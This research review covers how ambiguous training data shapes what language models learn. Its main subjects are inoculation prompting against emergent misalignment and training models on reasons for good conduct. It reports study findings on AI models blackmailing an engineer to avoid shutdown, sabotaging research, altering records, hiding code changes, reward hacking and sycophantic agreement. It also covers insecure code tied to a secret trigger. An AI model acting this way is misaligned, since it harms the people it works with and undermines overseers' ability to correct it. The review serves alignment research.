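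Swapping explanations between examples is less useful for testing template explanations like Si and colleagues'. All the examples with one label have the same explanation, so swapping within a label changes nothing. A comparison with explanations that name the competing feature is more informative.

### How instructions and examples add up

A common theory treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference: the model starts with some belief about which task it faces and updates it on the prompt. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, extend the theory to cover instructions. For two rules $A$ and $B$, an instruction $i$ and $N$ examples $(x_n,y_n)$, the log-odds are, leaving out a term for the test input,

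$$\ln\frac{P(A\mid\text{prompt})}{P(B\mid\text{prompt})} = \ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \ln\frac{P(i\mid A)}{P(i\mid B)} + \sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln\frac{P(x_n,y_n\mid A)}{P(x_n,y_n\mid B)}.$$

The first term is the model's preference before it has any evidence. The instruction adds a fixed amount, and repeating it adds nothing. An ambiguous example is equally likely under both rules, so it adds zero. If all the examples are ambiguous, the first two terms determine the choice, no matter how many examples there are. Each separating example adds evidence for the intended rule.

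The formula can also be used to compare GPT-3 with an ideal learner. If the ideal learner expects 5% of labels to be wrong, each separating example adds $\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx 2.9$ nats, and eight add 23.6, enough to overturn odds of 17 billion to one. Yet eight such examples hardly affected GPT-3's choice between sentiment and punctuation. Either GPT-3 gave them far less weight than the theory implies, or punctuation was never really among its candidate rules.

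*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models with an ideal learner. Each test sentence had two features, such as an animal and an outdoor location in "The duck is in the canyon", and either could determine whether the label was X or Y. With one example of each label, the task was ambiguous unless the instruction named the feature. When it did, people scored 100% on five of the six features, the largest instruction-tuned models came close, and the other models did poorly. Without that instruction, people mostly scored about 50%, as an ideal learner would, but they scored 100% when the feature was negation, so they evidently prefer some features to others.

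A second test used an uninformative instruction but increased the number of examples to 20. The features varied independently, so each example after the first had an even chance of separating them. The probability that both features still fit after $n$ examples is $2^{-(n-1)}$, or about one in 500,000 for 20 examples. The best model, text-davinci-002, did better than the human participants, but every model did considerably worse than the ideal learner.

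Fine-tuning can teach models to make better use of separating examples. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on 272 prompts in which two features competed, and it then performed as well as text-davinci-002 on features that had not appeared in the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on similar prompts where only one feature varied did not help. The model seems to have needed practice at choosing between features, not just practice with the format.

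Tong and colleagues give a purer case, in which small Transformers had to infer an arithmetic operation modulo 17. The example $(0,0)\to 0$ fits addition, subtraction and multiplication, while $(2,5)\to 7$ fits only addition. When every example separated the operations, the average error fell from 50% with one example to 1.4% with 16. When only a quarter did, the error was still 4.8% with 64 examples, which included 16 separating ones on average. The number of separating examples therefore mattered most, as it did in fine-tuning, but the ambiguous ones did slight harm. Part of the gap between 1.4% and 4.8% arises because the number of separating examples varied by chance from prompt to prompt.

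They also tested two much newer language models, Qwen models with 235 billion and 30 billion parameters, on matching countries to sports and companies to people. One set of examples fit several rules, and the other made the intended rule clearer:

| Task and model | 2 ambiguous | 8 ambiguous | 2 separating | 8 separating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport, 235B | 26.5% | 20.2% | 42.1% | 60.2% |
| Sport, 30B | 12.2% | 16.4% | 17.6% | 55.9% |
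| Person, 235B | 71.3% | 64.8% | 94.0% | 84.5% |
| Person, 30B | 73.5% | 82.0% | 90.8% | 99.0% |

The sport results fit the theory well because more ambiguous examples hardly helped, while more separating examples helped a lot. In the person task, the larger model got worse with more examples of either kind, which the theory doesn't predict. The two sets had only ten pairs each and contained different facts, so they may have differed in more than ambiguity. Current models still depend on which examples they get, but this test doesn't measure their preferences on conflict cases.

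Examples can also outweigh misleading wording if the wording is consistent. When Tong and colleagues used a multiplication sign for addition throughout a prompt, the Qwen models became more confident in the correct sum as the number of examples grew. When the signs varied from one example to the next, confidence stayed low and unstable. This test used a single fixed answer, so it demonstrates the effect more than it measures it.

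Ambiguous examples may affect more than classification. According to the forum post *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, examples in the prompt alone shifted three recent open models from their usual assistant persona to a Hitler persona, though some other datasets had no such effect. Adding ordinary assistant answers to the prompt slowed the change. Evidence in the prompt again had less effect on a more firmly established tendency. When fine-tuning had produced the persona, ordinary answers in the prompt restored about 68% of normal behaviour after two passes through the training data but only about 14% after five.

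### Writing a few-shot prompt

If the developer with the Spanish code wants to classify passages with a prompt instead of a trained classifier, the easiest improvement is to replace the labels X and Y with "code" and "prose". If the model is instruction-tuned, she can also add an instruction that names the feature. Si and colleagues tested these changes one at a time, so their results don't show how much a second change adds to the first.

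She should also choose the examples deliberately. With four examples, an irrelevant feature that is evenly split and independent of the labels still has a one-in-eight chance of fitting them. With 36 such features, an average of 4.5 would fit. More random examples would fix this, but only for features that vary independently. Language and content never vary independently in her data, so she has to write some examples in which they conflict.

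If she adds explanations, each should fit its own example and come before the label. On a conflict case, she can then check whether the model misjudged the content or described it correctly but gave the wrong label. The model's explanation can help her find mistakes in the prompt, but it doesn't prove which feature the model used.

She still needs to test the finished prompt on both kinds of conflict case, and again whenever she changes models. A ranking of features from fine-tuning won't replace this test, because even probes and fine-tuned models ranked features differently in *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*. If the feature she wants is mechanical, such as length or the last punctuation mark, she would do better to check it directly with a few lines of code.

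## Naming a feature or trait during fine-tuning

A developer can also add an instruction to the fine-tuning prompts. Some researchers name the intended feature so that the model learns to use it, and they normally keep the prompt at test time. Others name an unwanted trait and remove the prompt after training, hoping that the model will connect the trait with the prompt and show less of it once the prompt is gone. This second method is called inoculation prompting.

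### Naming the intended feature

In the forum study of 37 text features, naming a feature in the training prompt usually moved a fine-tuned model towards it. The author named each feature in each of the 663 pairs, giving 1,326 conditions. For example, the prompt for numerical density instructed the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else, and it specified when to answer X or Y. The control prompt had the same length and layout but named no feature, so neither can explain the difference.

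The models moved towards the named feature in the large majority of conditions, including most of those where they would otherwise have favoured a different feature. Those are the cases where a developer needs help. A model can move towards a feature without following it, but with the Spanish code, telling the model to distinguish code from prose was enough to make it classify by content.

Some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, did worse when the prompt named them. The author thinks they were already so strong that they had little room to gain. The 1.7-billion-parameter model was hard to steer towards lying, possibly because it is bad at recognising lies. At 27 billion parameters, naming worked well for lying and the other safety features.

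Naming the feature in an instruction hardly affected probes. The author put the instruction before the passage, so that the model could take it into account while reading, and trained a probe on the passage's average activations. Those activations determine which feature the probe prefers, and the instruction barely changed them. To change that preference, someone who uses a probe as a monitor would need counterexamples instead.

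The author appears to have kept the prompt when testing the fine-tuned models, so the results don't show how much the models learned from training with the instruction and how much they were following it at test time. Testing the same models with the neutral prompt would separate the two.

### Naming the unwanted trait

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite method in *Inoculation Prompting*, using data in which two traits always occurred together. They rewrote the correct answers to short maths problems in Spanish, all in capital letters. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capital letters when answering general questions.

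The researchers then trained other copies on the same data, in which Spanish and capitals always appeared together, but added one sentence as a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's message. They removed the sentence at test time. Copies trained with "You always speak in Spanish" answered general questions in English, often in capitals. Copies trained with "You always capitalize your responses" answered in Spanish and almost never in capitals.

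A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave similar results. The table shows its answers under two test prompts, neither of which mentions Spanish or capitals:

| Training prompt | Test prompt | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "You are a helpful assistant." | 1% | 3% |
| Names Spanish | The same | 35% | 4% |
| Names capitals | The same | 0% | 100% |
| Neutral | The same, plus "Be concise." | 2% | 0% |
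| Names Spanish | The same, plus "Be concise." | 75% | 0% |
| Names capitals | The same, plus "Be concise." | 0% | 96% |

Naming capitals separated the traits almost perfectly. Naming Spanish was less reliable, because 61% of the answers to the shorter test prompt either kept both traits or lost both. GPT-4.1 was also worse at learning to use capitals when the training prompt named Spanish, and Tan and colleagues don't know why.

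In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers added the Spanish prompt to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French at test time.

### Keeping bad behaviour from spreading

The more practical tests concern emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad behaviour also behaves badly on other subjects. Tan and colleagues used three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking (earning a reward in a way nobody intended) and unpopular tastes in art, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example, then tested without it on eight general questions, collecting 100 answers to each.

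The prompt greatly reduced misaligned answers for all three datasets and nearly eliminated them for insecure code. The models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, so the prompt had stopped the behaviour from spreading but hadn't removed it. The researchers wanted this result, but a developer who wanted secure code would need a different prompt or better data.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) replicated the effect in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. A strong inoculation prompt lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%. The prompts also worked better than placebo prompts, which don't ask for the trait.

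Tan and colleagues had made a similar comparison with insecure code:

| Content of the training prompt | Reduced misalignment? |
|---|---|
| The assistant is malicious and evil | Yes |
| The model writes code, often with a subtle error | Yes |
| The model writes code, and users often ask for it | No |
| A meaningless string of characters | No |

The prompt describing subtle errors and the one that only mentions writing code have nearly the same form, so the difference in their effects is good evidence that meaning matters. Wording matters too, since prompts containing "malicious" brought misalignment close to zero, while "You are evil" was much less effective.

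The description also has to include when the trait appears. In one dataset, the model wrote insecure code only if the user's message contained a secret trigger. A prompt saying that the assistant was evil when it saw "an unusual token" protected against the trigger without revealing it. Calling the assistant evil without mentioning a trigger was much less effective.

One result doesn't fit the rule that the prompt must match the trait's meaning. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by an owl-loving model made it name the owl as its favourite animal about 25% of the time, up from about 10%. A prompt about loving owls and a prompt about hating owls each prevented this increase, but a prompt about loving birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the training mostly made the word "owl" more prominent.

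### The proposed mechanism

According to Tan and colleagues, the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it in general. A simple hypothetical example shows how this could work. Suppose the log-odds of a Spanish answer are $a+bc$, where $a$ is the model's general tendency to answer in Spanish, $b$ is the effect of the prompt, and $c$ is 1 if the prompt is present and 0 if it isn't.

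1. Before training, $a=-7$, so the model answers in Spanish about once in 1,100 times.
2. The prompt "You always speak in Spanish" has an effect of $b=10$. With the prompt, the log-odds are 3, and 95% of answers are in Spanish.
3. A Spanish answer's influence on the next update is therefore 0.999 without the prompt and 0.05 with it.
4. Suppose training stops when the log-odds reach 5. Without the prompt, $a$ has to rise by 12, and the model then answers in Spanish 99% of the time.
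5. With the prompt, the log-odds only have to rise by 2. Gradient descent changes $a$ and $b$ equally, so $a$ rises by 1, to −6. After the developer removes the prompt, the model answers in Spanish about 0.25% of the time.

If this is right, a prompt should work only if the model already associates it with the trait. Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching Qwen that "Alice" answers in German and "Bob" in Spanish. They then fine-tuned it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice." The model still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they used the same prompt without the first stage, the model answered in German as Bob.

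In a similar test with Spanish in capitals, "You are Bob" worked about as well as naming Spanish directly. "You are Alice", which the model had learned to associate with capitals, worked less well than naming capitals. The associations therefore matter, but they don't fully predict how strong the effect is.

### A parallel set of experiments

Another group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), was testing the same idea and adopted the same name for it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they fine-tuned small models on four datasets. In the main comparisons, they replaced the inoculation prompt at test time with either a neutral prompt or one asking for good behaviour.

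| Task and model | Unwanted behaviour in the data | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Python problems, Qwen 2 7B | Code written only to pass the visible test | More correct solutions and less reward hacking |
| Restaurant reviews, Llama 3 8B | Reviews mentioning ambiance always have high scores | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Maths questions, Gemma 2B | The assistant always agrees with the user | Most prompts saying the user was right reduced agreement with wrong answers |
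| Replies to Reddit posts, Qwen 2 7B | Persuasive replies are also toxic | Four of five prompts reduced harassment |

The restaurant reviews directly test feature preference. In training, reviews that mentioned ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and all others had a score of 0 to 2. The test data reversed this correlation, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. The inoculation prompt used during training stated that reviews in the ambiance category had higher scores. Prompts that made the same claim about food or shoe size did much worse.

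The method was sensitive to small changes in wording. In the maths task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Fine-tuning with prompts that asked for praise made the models give less praise, but they still agreed with wrong answers.

Wichers and colleagues also give a formula for choosing a prompt. Let $T_0$ be how strongly the untrained model shows a trait without the prompt, $T_s$ how strongly it does so with the prompt, and $T^*$ the level in the training data. After training with the prompt, the level without it should be about

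$$T_{\text{after}} = T_0 + k\,(T^* - T_s),$$

where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over once the prompt is gone. For example, suppose $T_0=20$, $T^*=80$ and $k=1$ on a scale of 0 to 100. A prompt that raises the trait to 70 gives a final level of 30. A prompt that raises it to 90 gives 10, which is lower than before training.

In a comment on the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project also said that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't strengthen the bad behaviour. The team had originally expected the method to work because the instructions now matched the behaviour that training rewarded.

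The formula predicts that prompts which produce more of the trait before training protect better against it. The correlation between the two was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxicity, and 0.57 for both sycophancy and reward hacking in another model, Mixtral. But the prediction failed for the Qwen model on Python problems, where none of the prompts made the model hack before training, yet they still worked as inoculation. The prompts may have raised the probability of hacking too little for it to appear in the answers. If they didn't, something other than the proposed mechanism must have caused the protection.

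### Effects of any fixed prompt

A fixed prompt can suppress a trait even if the prompt is unrelated to that trait. If every training example has the same prompt, the model can learn the trait as a response to that prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalisation, meaning that the model learns to show a trait only when certain features of the context are present.

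The simple model also predicts that inoculating against Spanish would weaken capitals, the trait the developer wanted. Suppose the log-odds of capital letters also start at −7, with or without the Spanish prompt. They then have to rise by 12 to reach 5. If $a$ and $b$ share the change equally, $a$ only reaches −1, and the model uses capitals 27% of the time after the developer removes the prompt, compared with 99% if she had trained it without one.

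An equal split corresponds to $k=0.5$ in the formula. In a separate experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, Wichers and colleagues measured the effect on eight traits under four combinations of training data and prompt. They found that $k$ was usually close to 1, which means there was little conditionalisation. Riché and Warncke couldn't determine how much of the usual inoculation effect conditionalisation explains, but they think it depends strongly on the set-up.

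Comparing an inoculated model only with one trained without a prompt can therefore exaggerate the effect of the prompt's meaning. A model trained with a fixed placebo prompt is a better control. Placebo comparisons by Tan and colleagues and in the 2026 replication suggest that conditionalisation can't fully explain inoculation's effect, at least for emergent misalignment.

Varying the prompt's wording should make it harder for the model to tie everything it learns to one sentence. Riché and Warncke found that this sometimes restored the wanted trait but often made the prompt much worse at suppressing the unwanted one.

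An inoculation prompt can also suppress a wanted trait that is related to the unwanted one. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief, and inoculation against brevity left most of the playfulness intact. When the answers were empathetic and playful, inoculation against playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy. Asking for a playful answer tends to produce a more empathetic one, so the prompt made both traits less surprising.

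### Traits that other prompts bring back

An inoculated model may still show the trait when a prompt resembles the one from training. Tan and colleagues found that both "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" could bring back misaligned answers on unrelated subjects.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this systematically. One of their datasets combined 3,000 harmless examples with 90 question-and-answer pairs whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

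The researchers then asked the models their names, using the unusual format. Without inoculation, 31% of the answers were "Hitler". With inoculation and no system prompt at test time, the rate was at most 1% in seven of the ten copies. Putting the inoculation prompt back raised it to nearly 100%. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" gave 0% in some copies and 90% in others, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" produced substantial rates. These tests with other prompts excluded one copy in which inoculation had failed. A different inoculation prompt worked better because only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back.

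The training data is ambiguous in the same way as the Spanish code. Every example with the trait has the same prompt, so the model could connect the trait with the prompt's meaning, a few of its words, or something else about it. A test prompt with similar words but the opposite meaning is a conflict case. If it triggers the trait, the model has evidently learned to respond to something other than the meaning.

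Mixing ordinary data into the training set leaves similar triggers. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat, it gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of general questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to answer in the form of a Python string. Passing an ordinary test is therefore weak evidence that either method has removed the trait.

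The replication with 6.9-billion-parameter models was more encouraging, because some protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. Wichers and colleagues tested whether inoculation made models more likely to misbehave on request, and found that it did in two of the six models. One of those two, Qwen 2.5, also became more willing to follow other harmful instructions.

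### Reinforcement learning

Both 2025 papers on inoculation prompting used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed answers. The best-known test under reinforcement learning is MacDiarmid and colleagues' late-2025 study of reward hacking in Anthropic's production training. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation prompting substantially reduced emergent misalignment in that study. Tan and colleagues cite a study by Azarbal and colleagues in which a related method reduced the exploitation of flawed rewards.

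Choosing a prompt may be easier in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. Mallen points out in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's experiments, while he and his co-authors on the Wichers paper needed prompts that described the exact misbehaviour. One likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model usually writes its own training answers with the prompt in place, so the prompt has already made any misbehaviour in those answers likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the answers may contain a kind of cheating that a general prompt doesn't make likely.

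Dubiński and colleagues tested part of this idea with supervised fine-tuning. They had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B write false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained GPT-4.1 on either model's answers. Training a model on its own answers would normally change almost nothing, so they removed every answer containing a word that began with "a".

When tested with the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of general questions after training on its own answers, and to 21.6% after training on Qwen's. The version trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers under a similar harmless prompt or one with the opposite meaning. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. In another experiment, training on the reasoning behind the answers reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. These experiments imitate only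 some aspects of reinforcement learning, so they can't show how many triggers remained in Anthropic's models.

### What inoculation can't teach

Removing an unwanted trait doesn't teach the model what to do instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) tested inoculation on a rebuilt version of the maths task and found that the models rarely corrected the user's mistakes. Wichers and colleagues had measured how often a model confirmed a wrong answer, but a model can stop confirming wrong answers without giving the right ones. The user was always right in their training data, so it contained no examples of corrections.

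The developer with the Spanish code would have a similar problem if she inoculated against language by training with the prompt "Answer X if the passage is in Spanish" and removing it afterwards. If the model follows the prompt, it already gets every training label right, so training puts little pressure on it to learn about content. The restaurant reviews were different because ambiance only narrowed the score to a range, and the model still had to read the review to choose a number. When the data is perfectly ambiguous, it is probably better to name content in the prompt and keep the prompt at test time.

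## Training language models on the reasons for behaviour

A developer who wants a model to sort passages can name the right feature in the prompt and leave it there. This is harder to do for an assistant's conduct, because she can't foresee every situation it will face. Suppose an assistant that handles a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In a training transcript, it declines to blackmail him. At least three rules fit this transcript:

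- avoid blackmail in scenarios like this one
- obey the developer, who has approved the shutdown
- don't coerce people

If the developer later orders the assistant to threaten a supplier, the assistant should comply under the second rule and refuse under the third, while the first may not apply. More transcripts of the same kind would fit all three rules equally well. But the assistant's reply can also give a reason for declining, and some developers now train models on such replies.

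### Anthropic's experiments with dilemmas

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In the three test scenarios, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Opus 4 had chosen blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*.

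At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in unfamiliar situations the model relied on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. In the research scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the prompt called it Claude than when it used another name.

The researchers fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on several datasets and averaged the rate of harmful actions over the three scenarios:

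| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, filtered for good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about values in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In every transcript in the first dataset, the assistant declined to do something very similar to what it would be tempted to do in the test, but training on about 10,000 of these transcripts had only a small effect.

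The researchers added a system prompt while the model was writing responses so that the responses would include more reasoning. The most effective prompt described an assistant that is open about its uncertainty, opposes deception and leaves final decisions to humans. They removed this prompt before training, so the model learned to respond that way without it. Inoculation prompting instead keeps its prompt during training and removes it afterwards. In the shorter account, the responses were rewritten to include deliberation about values.

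"Reasoning" here means the explanation the assistant shows the user. The researchers switched off extended thinking, the separate text in which a model works through a problem before answering, so the results don't show what training on hidden reasoning would do.

In the advice dataset, the user rather than the assistant faces the dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be able to do without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, discusses the risks, and suggests ways to speed up decisions while keeping people in charge.

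For each of these examples, Claude drafted a user's question and revised it, then wrote a response and revised that to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Leaving out the final revision of the responses raised the rate of harmful actions to 19%, while leaving out the revision of the questions raised it only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

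The advice result is harder to explain with the rule "avoid blackmail in scenarios like this one", because the training examples were so unlike the test. That rule is a more plausible explanation for the models trained on dilemmas like the test, which did not improve on a separate automated assessment of conduct. The model trained on advice did best on that assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never chose blackmail. In situations unlike its training, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

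According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. The test is therefore less informative than it was. In later simulations, Anthropic still found frontier models taking harmful actions, such as altering records and hiding a code change.

### Did the reasons make the difference?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. However, their comparisons don't isolate the reasons, because the system prompt could change anything about a response, including its content, tone and care. In their published examples, the assistant gives reasons even without the system prompt, refusing to sabotage a competitor because doing so "would compromise my integrity". With the prompt, it discusses ethics more and also proposes challenging the unfair decision openly. The two datasets therefore differ in how much reasoning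 they contain, which values it appeals to and what the assistant plans to do.

The final revision of the advice has the same problem. Even the unrevised responses came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, so they probably contained reasons too. If so, the rise to 19% is evidence that the quality or content of a response matters, not that any explanation is enough. The number of examples is a less likely cause, since the researchers got similar results for several of the datasets after cutting each to 8,000 transcripts.

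Anthropic also built the training data, ran the tests and had a commercial interest in the outcome. No one seems to have published an independent replication of the advice result.

Even if the reasons did cause the improvement, it isn't clear which principle the model learned. The advice data favours human oversight and accepted norms, so it fits both "defer to the people in charge" and "don't coerce people". After this training, one model that declined to blackmail an engineer appealed to both principles, calling the threat unethical and arguing that the company had properly approved the shutdown. Both principles rule out blackmail in this scenario, so we can't tell from a perfect score which one the model learned.

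A matched comparison could separate them by using the same prompts and decisions throughout and changing only the text that follows the decision:

| Text after "I won't use this information" | Prediction if the developer orders a threat |
|---|---|
| A summary of the emails | Follows the model's existing preference |
| "The company has the right to replace me" | More likely to make the threat |
| "Threatening people is wrong" | More likely to refuse |

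The three versions should have the same length, tone and amount of detail. The same model should write all three, with the same number of revisions and the same filter, and several copies should be trained on each version with different seeds. The threat the developer orders has to be mild enough that the original model sometimes obeys, or every copy will refuse. If both versions with reasons reduce blackmail but the copies trained on them respond alike to the developer's order, the copies have probably learned something common to both versions, such as a habit of deliberating, rather than the stated principle.

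### Documents about an assistant's principles

Developers can also teach principles before the model learns to hold conversations. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes large numbers of texts, such as articles, blog posts and stories, about how an assistant behaves and why. Developers then train another model on these texts as they would on ordinary web pages. Researchers often call this stage midtraining when it comes between pretraining and the training that produces an assistant.

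Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In a story, the narrator can describe a character's motives as well as its actions, which is hard to do in a chat transcript. With a large dataset of this kind, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the documents were not about the blackmail scenario. These models started from a base model with only a small amount of general chat training, so the figures aren't comparable with the 22% for Sonnet 4.

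About 12,000 of the stories showed characters who set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding them to the other documents cut harmful actions by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content caused this reduction or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

To compare training on documents with training on chats, the researchers converted each document into a chat in which the user asks a question and the assistant answers with the document's content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better than models trained on the chats, and made up less about it. The difference was much smaller on open-ended questions about values.

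One possible explanation is that pretraining has already taught the model to absorb facts from documents, whereas chats mainly teach it how an assistant talks. Suppose a model trains on a chat where the assistant confidently states that Claude's constitution covers some subject, and the model has never read this before. It could learn the fact, or it could learn that assistants confidently make such claims without knowing whether they are true. Kutasov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and say they don't fully understand the result.

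A model that knows the principles may not act on them. Models that recalled more of the constitution did tend to blackmail less, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had not just memorised the text. But these models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents, so more training could have improved both recall and conduct without one causing the other. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

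### The Gemini 3 Flash experiments

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar attempt to instil a list of desirable traits in Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote documents about a world in which Gemini has these traits, and chats in which the assistant shows them. For the chats, the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro answered difficult requests for advice with the relevant trait in its system prompt, then revised its answers. The team removed the system prompt before training.

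The four tests of conduct differed from the training data in various ways:

- The model plays a therapist, and a simulated client tries to get it to confirm his delusions.
- It works as an agent under pressure to meet a target by breaking a constraint.
- It faces a conflict with its own goals or a threat to its autonomy, as in the blackmail scenario.
- An auditing model tries to make it violate a trait over five turns of conversation.

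Fine-tuning on the chats mildly to significantly improved conduct on all four tests. Training on documents helped on most of the tests and often added to the benefit of the chats. General ability changed little in the final models. The team did not compare training on responses with reasons to training on otherwise identical responses without them, so the results are evidence for the training method as a whole but don't show whether the explanations in particular helped.

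Here too, the first models trained on documents could name the desired traits more often but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team spent many weeks training on documents without good results, and some attempts badly damaged the model's general ability. They suspect that starting from a pretrained model helped, because training on documents then couldn't erase chat skills. They also think a fuller description of the traits, with advice on when not to follow them, worked better than a short list, but they didn't test this separately.

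Some of their failures came from ambiguous training data. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, they used examples in which asking was always reasonable. "Ask when the request is unclear" and "always ask" fit these examples equally well, and the model asked for clarification even when given the question "What is 1+1?" Adding ordinary chat data helped with such problems, probably because it contains situations where the trait isn't needed.

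The synthetic chats contained no tool calls, so some models became worse at using tools. On a test of harmful actions, a model that can no longer use a tool can appear to refuse to misuse it, especially if it makes up an excuse. When the rate of harmful actions falls, it is therefore necessary to check whether the model could still have carried them out.

The team also tested whether style explained the improvement on the delusion test. Many training responses began by validating the user's feelings, and many others began with a direct verdict on what the user had said. Removing the validating responses lowered the share of validating openings in the model's answers from 26% to 20%, and removing the direct responses lowered the share of direct openings from 52% to 41%. Both resulting models did about as well on the test as one trained on the full dataset, and much better than one trained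 without synthetic data. Neither opening was therefore necessary for the improvement, though other features of style could have contributed.

### Documents with the opposite message

Training a model on many documents about AI safety could change its behaviour whatever the documents recommend, so a model trained without them is not a sufficient control. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) therefore adds a better one. It compares a model trained on about 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which AIs act well with a control trained on the same amount of scenarios in which AIs act badly, and with a third model trained on neither. All three models were similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini. They were then trained to reason about mathematics, code and other subjects, but received no safety training.

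On multiple-choice questions close to the training documents, the models ranked in the expected order. On more realistic chat tests, the models trained on the two sets of documents mostly performed similarly, except that the one trained on documents with good examples did better on a blackmail test and the one trained on documents with bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On tests with agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

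Models trained on either set of documents scored at least as high on the chat tests as the model trained without documents. OpenAI suggests that the documents made AI alignment more prominent to the model, however the characters behaved. A similar effect could account for part of Anthropic's fall from 65% to 19%, since its baseline had no synthetic documents.

The two companies' results don't directly contradict each other, because both the documents and the later training differed. OpenAI's documents showed AIs choosing between a good and a bad action, while Anthropic's also discussed Claude's own principles at length. In Anthropic's experiments, the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning, but that stage rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to technical problems.

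### The same examples with two different motives

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the large AI companies, is the most direct test of ambiguous conduct. It is set in an invented world where an AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to crews. The dispatcher can follow a charter, with rules for choosing among the qualified crews such as preferring the one that has had the fewest runs that year, or it can maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

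Both sets of documents came from the same plan, and the same language model wrote each planned document twice, once for each motive. After training on one set, a model learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. The researchers then tested it on cases where they led to different choices. These are the results for GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters:

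| Motive in the documents | Fine-tuning examples | Choices that follow the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

When the training examples were purely ambiguous, the documents almost completely determined which rule the model followed. The documents had the same range of formats and the same writers, so general quality and style are unlikely to explain the difference. However, many documents worked through particular decisions, so they demonstrated what to do as well as giving reasons.

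Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with conflict cases undid most of this, even though each set contained more than 46,000 documents and the model read them four times. Counterexamples had a similar advantage over ambiguous examples in ordinary fine-tuning.

One charter model followed the charter in 90% of conflict cases and the other in 13%. In conversation, their answers still showed about equal knowledge of the charter, and they claimed at similar rates to prefer following rules to making a profit, so asking them about their principles would not have revealed the change in behaviour.

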